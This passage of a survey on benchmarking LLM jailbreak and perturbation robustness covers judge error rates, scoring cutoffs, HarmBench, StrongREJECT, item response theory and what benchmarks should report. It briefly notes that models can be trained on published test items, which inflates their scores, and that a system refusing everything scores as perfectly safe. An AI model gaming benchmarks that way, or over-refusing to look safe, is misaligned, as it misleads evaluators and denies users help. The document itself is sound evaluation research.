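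Other disagreements are plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator did not count, and 32 of them were apparently refusals. Results can also disagree because of the cutoff grade at which a response counts as a success. When a GPT-4o judge graded harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if grades of 3 and above counted, and 1.3% if only the top grade did.

The HarmBench classifier's error rates differ between models in real data. Its counts imply that it recognised 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3, mostly because it missed responses to requests for misinformation. Correcting both scores with error rates pooled over the two models would give 6.9% and 2.4%, which widens the false gap. The counts are small and the labels are one person's judgement, so they illustrate the problem but give only a rough measure of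 its size.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger effect from changing the scoring method. One of their eight attack methods ranked first when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, scoring 96.0%. It ranked last when an LLM judge rated how specific and convincing the responses were, scoring 2.7%. Of 50 responses examined, 31 only restated the request.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high attack success rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

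### What a fixed evaluator solves

Standard benchmarks deal with part of this by giving everyone the same evaluator. *HarmBench* (2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models in one framework. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduces an evaluator that gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. *JailbreakBench* (2024) chose its judge by testing candidates on 300 responses that three experts had labelled. A simple rule-based judge agreed with the experts only 56% of the time. The benchmark also bars entrants from using the chosen judge to develop their attacks or defences, which could otherwise be tuned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

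A fixed evaluator applies the same criterion and cutoff in every paper, so two teams can no longer get different rates merely because they define success differently. But the evaluator can still make more errors on one system than on another, as the HarmBench classifier did on Llama-3. The number of tries can also still differ between papers unless the benchmark fixes that too.

StrongREJECT checked for uneven errors across attack methods and found that its evaluator stayed close to human labels for every method tested. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only the attack methods and models tested, and only the original evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with a different judge model, and they warn that the original validation does not apply to this version. Mu also replaced the underlying model in most of the evaluators, so those results compare evaluation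 procedures rather than the products people use.

Two scores can sometimes be compared even if they come from different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic language in Canada, where English and French need different tests but should share one definition. The same procedure can also measure different things at different times. If developers train a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the new version's score doesn't measure the same thing as the old version's.

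### Applying both conditions to perturbation benchmarks

Binette and Reiter (2024) make the same demand of evaluations in general. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, they borrow the idea of an estimand from clinical trial guidelines and ask evaluators to specify the metric, the population it covers, how they obtain the data, and how they summarise it. These specifications have little in common across three perturbation benchmarks.

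| | TREvaL | RobustAlpacaEval | Brittlebench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Reward-model rating | Chance that a judge prefers the answer to a reference | Correct option |
| Population | Questions from a search engine | Requests to an assistant | Exam questions |
| Changes | Misspelled, swapped or replaced words | Ten paraphrases | Fifteen fixed changes |
| Summary | Percentage fall in the average | Worst, average and best wording of each request | Largest fall in each group of changes |

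A drop of 5 on one of these benchmarks therefore can't be called smaller than a drop of 10 on another. Comparing two models within one benchmark is safer, but both models still have to be tested under the same conditions. PromptRobust tested GPT-4 on prompts crafted against ChatGPT, but other models on prompts crafted against themselves, so its GPT-4 results don't meet this condition.

The number of wordings has the same effect as the number of attack attempts. In the study by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5's failure rate rose from 6.20% with one paraphrase per question to 14.57% with five. If every paraphrase of every question had an independent 6.20% chance of failure, five paraphrases would have produced a rate of 27%. The failures must have been concentrated in certain questions, so here too one rate does not determine the other.

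Perturbation benchmarks have one advantage over most attack studies, because they subtract one score from another for the same model. If the scorer's error rates are the same for clean and perturbed prompts, its false positives largely cancel:

*observed drop* = (TPR − FPR) × *true drop*.

Given the judge's error rates for each system, a true drop of 10 points would appear as 8.5 points for system A and 7 points for system B. That is a much smaller distortion than the 12-point gap between the two systems' attack success rates.

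But perturbations can change the scorer's error rates. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with or without a perturbation, and the scoring program never credits a wrong answer. If the perturbation changes the layout of the replies, so that the program recognises 98% of correct replies to clean prompts but only 90% of correct replies to perturbed ones, measured accuracy will fall from 78.4% to 72.0%. This 6.4-point drop is as large as some of the word-level losses in Brittlebench, and it would come entirely from the scorer. To correct for this when comparing two models' drops, evaluators would need labelled answers from both models under both conditions, four samples in all.

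Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, bring this paired design to attacks. They send eight models the same 264 harmful requests in plain and altered form, use the same evaluators for both, and report

*resilience gap* = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to altered requests.

The share of unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The LLM judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. If they mislabeled the same share of safe responses in both conditions, the true gap would be somewhat larger. If the altered requests drew odd responses that the judges misread more often, the gap could be smaller.

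Three of the models had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have been robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or refused anything that looked like an attack, harmful or not. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing would also get a perfect safety score.

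In other respects the argument applies less strongly to ordinary perturbation benchmarks. Exam questions have agreed answers, so people seldom dispute what counts as success, though they often do with open questions. Most users also type a question only once, so the average score over realistic wordings is a natural quantity to estimate for everyday use.

Large differences can also survive substantial measurement error. Wan and colleagues tested a second, far more effective attack method, and all eight evaluators ranked it above the first, by margins of 58 to 91 points. If a judge's false-positive rate varies between 5% and 20% across systems and its true-positive rate is constant, its errors can create a gap of at most 15 points between two systems with the same true rate. A 40-point gap would therefore have to be at least partly real, but many differences between models on perturbation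 benchmarks are under 5 points.

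## Methods for putting different benchmarks on a common scale

Six of the main robustness benchmarks differ at almost every step.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Answer format | Perturbations | Scorer | Summary number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | Language understanding, translation, maths | Mostly closed | Instructions altered by a search for damage | Fixed rules | Performance drop rate |
| TREvaL | Search-engine questions | Open | Misspelled, swapped or replaced words | Reward model | Performance drop rate |
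| RobustAlpacaEval | Requests to an assistant | Open | Ten paraphrases | LLM judge | Worst, average and best win rate |
| TrustGen | Questions with and without known answers | Closed, short-answer and open | 14 kinds of everyday noise | Known answer or LLM judge | Share of unchanged answers, or share of ties |
| Brittlebench | Exams, maths, programming | Closed and short-answer | 15 fixed changes | Known answer | Largest fall per group, brittleness score |
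| ToolRobustBench | Single calls to software tools | Tool call and its result | 14 changes to the request, tool, output or environment | Fixed rules | Clean minus perturbed success |

No two of the benchmarks use the same perturbations. PromptRobust and TREvaL use the same summary metric, but TREvaL computes it from reward scores, which have no natural zero.

### Three headline figures

PromptRobust, Brittlebench and ToolRobustBench should be the easiest to compare, because all three mostly grade answers as right or wrong. PromptRobust reports a 33% drop for its most harmful attack. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues report a drop of about 21%. For ToolRobustBench, Zheng and colleagues report that success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to an average of 70.8% over the four groups of perturbations, a loss of 27.1 points.

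Brittlebench's 21% is the smallest of these three figures, but it is a drop in percentage points for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, under one perturbation. Because that model's clean score was low, the drop is 50% of it, the largest relative drop of the three. ToolRobustBench's figure is an average over all its models and perturbations. The same average for Brittlebench's exams, over eight models and 15 perturbations, is only 2.8 points.

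| Benchmark | Headline | Average over all models and perturbations, as a share of the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | 33% | about 21% |
| Brittlebench | 21.61 points | about 4% |
| ToolRobustBench | 27.1 points | about 28% |

The last column uses one unit and one kind of average, but it still can't be used to rank the benchmarks by how fragile models are on them. PromptRobust searched for damaging instructions, while Brittlebench applied fixed rules. ToolRobustBench used three levels of severity, and at the mildest level alone the average loss would have been 11 points. The three studies also tested different models. To compare the benchmarks properly, researchers would need to do new runs with the same models on all three, choose perturbations in the same way, match their strength and remove the items that no longer have a recoverable answer.

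### Shared perturbation code

The shared catalogue in *perturber* is meant to let different teams apply the same edits. A user supplies a text, the name of a perturbation, its settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices), and the software returns the altered text. All 63 rule-based perturbations in the developer's tests gave identical output over 20 repeats and five seeds. The catalogue lists random character errors separately from realistic typing slips. An optional set of ten perturbations runs Brittlebench's own code, so a new study can reproduce that benchmark's changes.

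Two teams using the same software can still produce different inputs if they choose different settings, such as errors in 10% or 50% of words. Another 16 perturbations, including the paraphrases, use a language model and may come out differently each time, so researchers would have to share the altered prompts themselves to ensure identical inputs.

Teams that share code can also score the results differently. One entry swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". On every model in the developer's preview, this changed around fifty answers but barely changed average accuracy. Two teams using identical prompts could therefore correctly report "no effect" and "fifty changed answers", depending on whether they measured average accuracy or counted changed answers.

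### Publishing results for every item

If both teams published the grade for each item in each wording, anyone could calculate either figure. DOVE, a dataset that Habba and colleagues released in 2025, provides this kind of data on a large scale. It contains models' predictions under many variations of a prompt, including changes to the layout and the order of the answer options. With such data, a reader can calculate the average drop, the worst case, strict accuracy or the brittleness score without running a model again.

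Other researchers have reused such data. Mizrahi and colleagues released their grades for thousands of instruction templates, and *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used those grades to test a new estimation method on two of its three benchmarks.

Item-level results can also reveal faulty items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models' answers to about 21,000 items, and treated an item as suspicious if stronger models were less likely to agree with its answer key. GPT-5.4, combining the verdicts of several strong models, judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. That figure is a little high, because disagreement by strong models was also what made an item suspicious. A similar search might find perturbed questions whose original answer is no longer correct, since strong models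 would tend to answer the new question instead.

If the scoring program made mistakes, others need the models' replies as well as the grades to rescore them. No dataset contains results for models or perturbations that nobody tested.

Publishing test items also has a drawback, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with the faulty answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They think the likely explanations are accidental training on the test data or tuning to the benchmark. They could detect this only because they had results for every item.

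### Agreement between rankings

Two benchmarks can be compared by how they rank the same models, even if one reports points and the other win rates. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, mention an existing method of this kind, Benchmark Agreement Testing, which measures how consistently different leaderboards rank models.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, turn the idea into a score for each benchmark:

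*ranking consistency* = average of τ(*r*, *r*ⱼ) over the other benchmarks *j* in the same field,

where *r* is the benchmark's ranking of the models, *r*ⱼ is another benchmark's, and τ is Kendall's tau. They applied it to 15 ordinary benchmarks and 11 open models, and count anything above 0.7 as high. The scores ran from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for ARC and SuperGPQA. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.7 still leaves about eight pairs in opposite orders.

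A benchmark that measures something new should disagree with older ones, so a low agreement score doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. AIME 2024 agreed least with the others but had the highest overall quality score of the 15 benchmarks, because it did well on the other two measures that Qian and colleagues use.

Applying the method to robustness means ranking models by how much their scores drop. This requires benchmarks that tested the same models, which is rarely the case. ToolRobustBench and Brittlebench have no models in common. TREvaL and RobustAlpacaEval share three, all from the Llama 2 family. The table gives the drops for these three models in each benchmark's own points.

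| Model | TREvaL: average fall | RobustAlpacaEval: original wording minus average | RobustAlpacaEval: best wording minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3.3 | 6.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 3.9 | 3.5 | 47.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 3.2 | 3.0 | 45.5 |

TREvaL's ranking has a tau of 0.33 with each of the two RobustAlpacaEval rankings, which have a tau of −0.33 with each other. The choice of summary number therefore matters at least as much here as the choice of benchmark. But three models are far too few for a firm conclusion, because tau can take only four values and two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six. A small gap in scores, like the one between 3.2 and 3.3, could also easily be chance. Even with six models, unrelated rankings reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time.

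Two rankings can also correlate highly but disagree about what comes first. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, with 200 questions per sample, the average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.86, but four different prompts came first in the five samples. The correlation was high because the clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, even though the good ones kept changing places. The same problem could arise when ranking models to find the most robust one.

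### How far one perturbation reorders models

Romanou and colleagues used rank agreement within a single benchmark. They ranked six open models on each task before and after a single perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. *perturber* describes this as two models swapping places in 63% of cases, which overstates how often a given pair swaps. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap in any one of them changes the ranking.

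The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the clean and perturbed rankings for some of the perturbations. If only two adjacent models in a ranking of six swap places, the correlation is 0.94.

| Perturbation | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Padding with spaces | 0.87 | 0.81 |
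| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Deleted stop words | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Padding with quotation marks | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Padding with line breaks | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Padding, whose losses varied most from model to model, does the most to reorder them.

The order of the models is much steadier when scores are averaged over the six exams. Without worked examples, only six of the 15 perturbations change the overall order, each by a single swap of neighbours. Four of the six swap Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose clean averages are only 1.74 points apart. Padding with line breaks, which has the lowest correlation in the table, doesn't change the overall order. The 63% is therefore more of a concern for rankings on single tasks than for a leaderboard that combines several. But with worked examples in the prompt, typos moved Qwen3-32B from first place to fourth on the overall average.

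Models with nearly equal scores can change order even without a perturbation. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored hundreds of models on half of each benchmark's items, keeping those on which model families of equal ability differed least. The overall rankings changed little, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.90 on all five benchmarks. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order. Random halves also reversed 11% to 35% of such pairs. A change of order between two models this close is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation affected them differently.

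### Item response theory

Rankings discard the size of the differences between models. Item response theory, the method from educational testing that Choi and colleagues used to check judges, tries to keep it by putting all the models and all the questions on one scale. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty *b*, and

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' right and wrong answers. A model then gets more credit for a given score on a set of hard questions than for the same score on an equally long set of easy ones, so two models can be compared even if they answered different questions.

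A fuller version has four properties for each item:

*P*(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, for instance by guessing, and *d* is the chance that a very strong model does. A multiple-choice question with four options might have a *c* of 0.25. A *d* close to zero suggests that the answer key is wrong, and Land and Bikel used this clue. The parameter *a* sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones.

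Zhou and colleagues fitted the fuller version to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using neural networks to estimate the properties. The fit correctly predicted 80% of held-out answers, compared with about 72% for older fitting methods. Because all 12 models took all 11 benchmarks, the items ended up on one scale. The study shows that one fit can cover very different benchmarks, though it did not involve perturbations.

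The scale could help with robustness because the same loss of ability costs a different number of points on easy and hard tests. Under the simple formula, a perturbation that costs a model one unit of ability has these effects:

| Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 |

The perturbation would look almost harmless on a benchmark with very easy questions. The formula treats all three rows as the same loss if the perturbation makes every item harder by the same amount.

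### Estimating many templates from few runs

The cost of testing many wordings is one reason why benchmarks report so few. PromptEval, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues, uses item response theory to reduce it. It works on one language model at a time, and the templates take the place of the test-takers:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)),

where θᵢ is how well template *i* suits the model and βⱼ is the difficulty of question *j*.

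The program first chooses a small part of the grid of templates and questions, so that every template and every question gets about the same number of runs. It then fits the formula to the results and predicts the rest of the grid. The estimated score of a template combines what the program saw with what it predicts:

*estimated score* = λ × (observed accuracy) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted accuracy on the other questions),

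where λ is the share of the questions tried with that template. Suppose a template has been tried on 5 of 100 questions and 4 answers were right. If the formula predicts 70% on the other 95, the estimate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 70% = 70.5%.

Simple averages would be useless with so few runs. Each BIG-bench Hard task has 100 questions and between 136 and 188 templates. With a budget of 200 runs per task, each template gets one or two questions, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval corrects for how hard those questions were. Its better versions also use the wording or punctuation of the templates, so that results for one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

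PromptEval estimated the spread of scores more accurately than simple averages on all three benchmarks tested. Its estimate of the median over all templates was usually accurate after 200 runs, about 1% of the full grid. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates for 100 templates using only as many runs as two full templates require, or 2% of the total. They say the method generally needs as many runs as two to four full templates. Estimating scores for the best and worst templates takes more runs than estimating the median, which is a drawback for robustness work, where the lowest scores often matter most.

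The method also applies to judges. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded judging instructions and had it grade four models of similar ability. The models' ranking changed under 36% of the instructions. With about 2% of the judgements, PromptEval again estimated the spread of scores much better than simple averages.

PromptEval estimates how a model's average score varies across templates, but it provides little information about individual answers. Its formula assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount. If a template makes half the questions easier and the other half harder, the changes cancel out and the template appears to have no effect. Researchers who want strict accuracy or the share of changed answers still have to run the same questions under several templates. PromptEval's estimates also apply only to the templates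 that researchers choose.

### Linking two scales

An item response scale has no fixed zero or unit. Land and Bikel explain that adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and that the program can offset a change of unit by adjusting *a*. They therefore set the average ability of their models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the average of those models. The same model might get −0.5 on a benchmark that tested stronger models.

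To connect two such scales, researchers need models or questions that appear on both. Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale and −1, −0.5 and 0 on the second. Doubling the second set and adding 2 gives the first set, and the same conversion then applies to every other model on the second scale. Researchers can also calculate a conversion from the difficulties of shared questions. Two shared models are enough to calculate a conversion, but a third is needed to check it. With no shared models or questions, any conversion fits the data equally well.

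For robustness, the formula would need another term, for example

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b* − *s*)),

where *s* is the ability that the model loses under a given perturbation and is zero for clean prompts. Because *s* is the difference between two positions on one scale, the arbitrary zero cancels. The unit doesn't, so two benchmarks would still need shared models or shared questions before anyone could compare their values of *s*.

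None of the studies above links two robustness scales in this way. The closest example is Habba and colleagues (2026), which Zheng and Yang cite for using fixed reference items to keep scores comparable as a set of benchmarks changes. The links available today would be weak because TREvaL and RobustAlpacaEval share only three models and, as Zheng and Yang point out, conventional fitting methods can be unreliable when there are few models.

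More basically, one number may not be enough to describe what the benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues assume a single ability and say that this generally holds for language models. Zheng and Yang instead selected the number of dimensions from the data and got between 8 and 128 for each benchmark. The studies conflict less than this suggests, because Zhou and colleagues had 12 models, too few to reveal many separate dimensions, while Zheng and Yang had thousands. But robustness looks even less like a single quantity than ability does. In Brittlebench, word-level changes lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 by similar amounts, but padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score about nine times as much as Claude Opus 4.5's. In AgentPerturb, models' robustness on professional tasks was almost unrelated to their robustness on software tasks. Linking two such benchmarks would treat two different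 properties as one. Separate scales for typos, padding and faulty tool outputs would be easier to defend.

### What a benchmark should report

Most of the obstacles to comparison come from missing information, which benchmark designers could publish at little extra cost:

- The reply and the grade for every item in every wording. An average can hide fifty changed answers, as the swaps of confusable words did.
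- The altered prompts themselves, with the code, settings and seed. The legal benchmark that promised one typo every four words printed an example with an error in every second word.
- The share of altered items that still have a recoverable answer. In ToolRobustBench, the seven models together solved only one of the 48 tasks with the most severe loss of evidence.
- The scorer's error rates on clean and perturbed prompts, for each model. Option-probability scoring made Gemma-2's accuracy swing widely between templates, while a judge with the answer key found almost no change.
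- Results from repeated runs of the clean prompt. Without them, nobody can tell how many of TrustGen's lost ties came from its perturbations.
- The clean score, the average perturbed score and the worst one, with the number of perturbations behind them. Brittlebench's loss is 21.61 points by one summary and 2.8 by another.
- A margin of error for the difference between any two models that the authors rank. Up to 47% of near-tied pairs changed places when Zheng and Yang changed the mix of questions.
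- Scores for several downloadable models that other benchmarks have also tested. Brittlebench and ToolRobustBench share no model, so their scales can't be linked at all.
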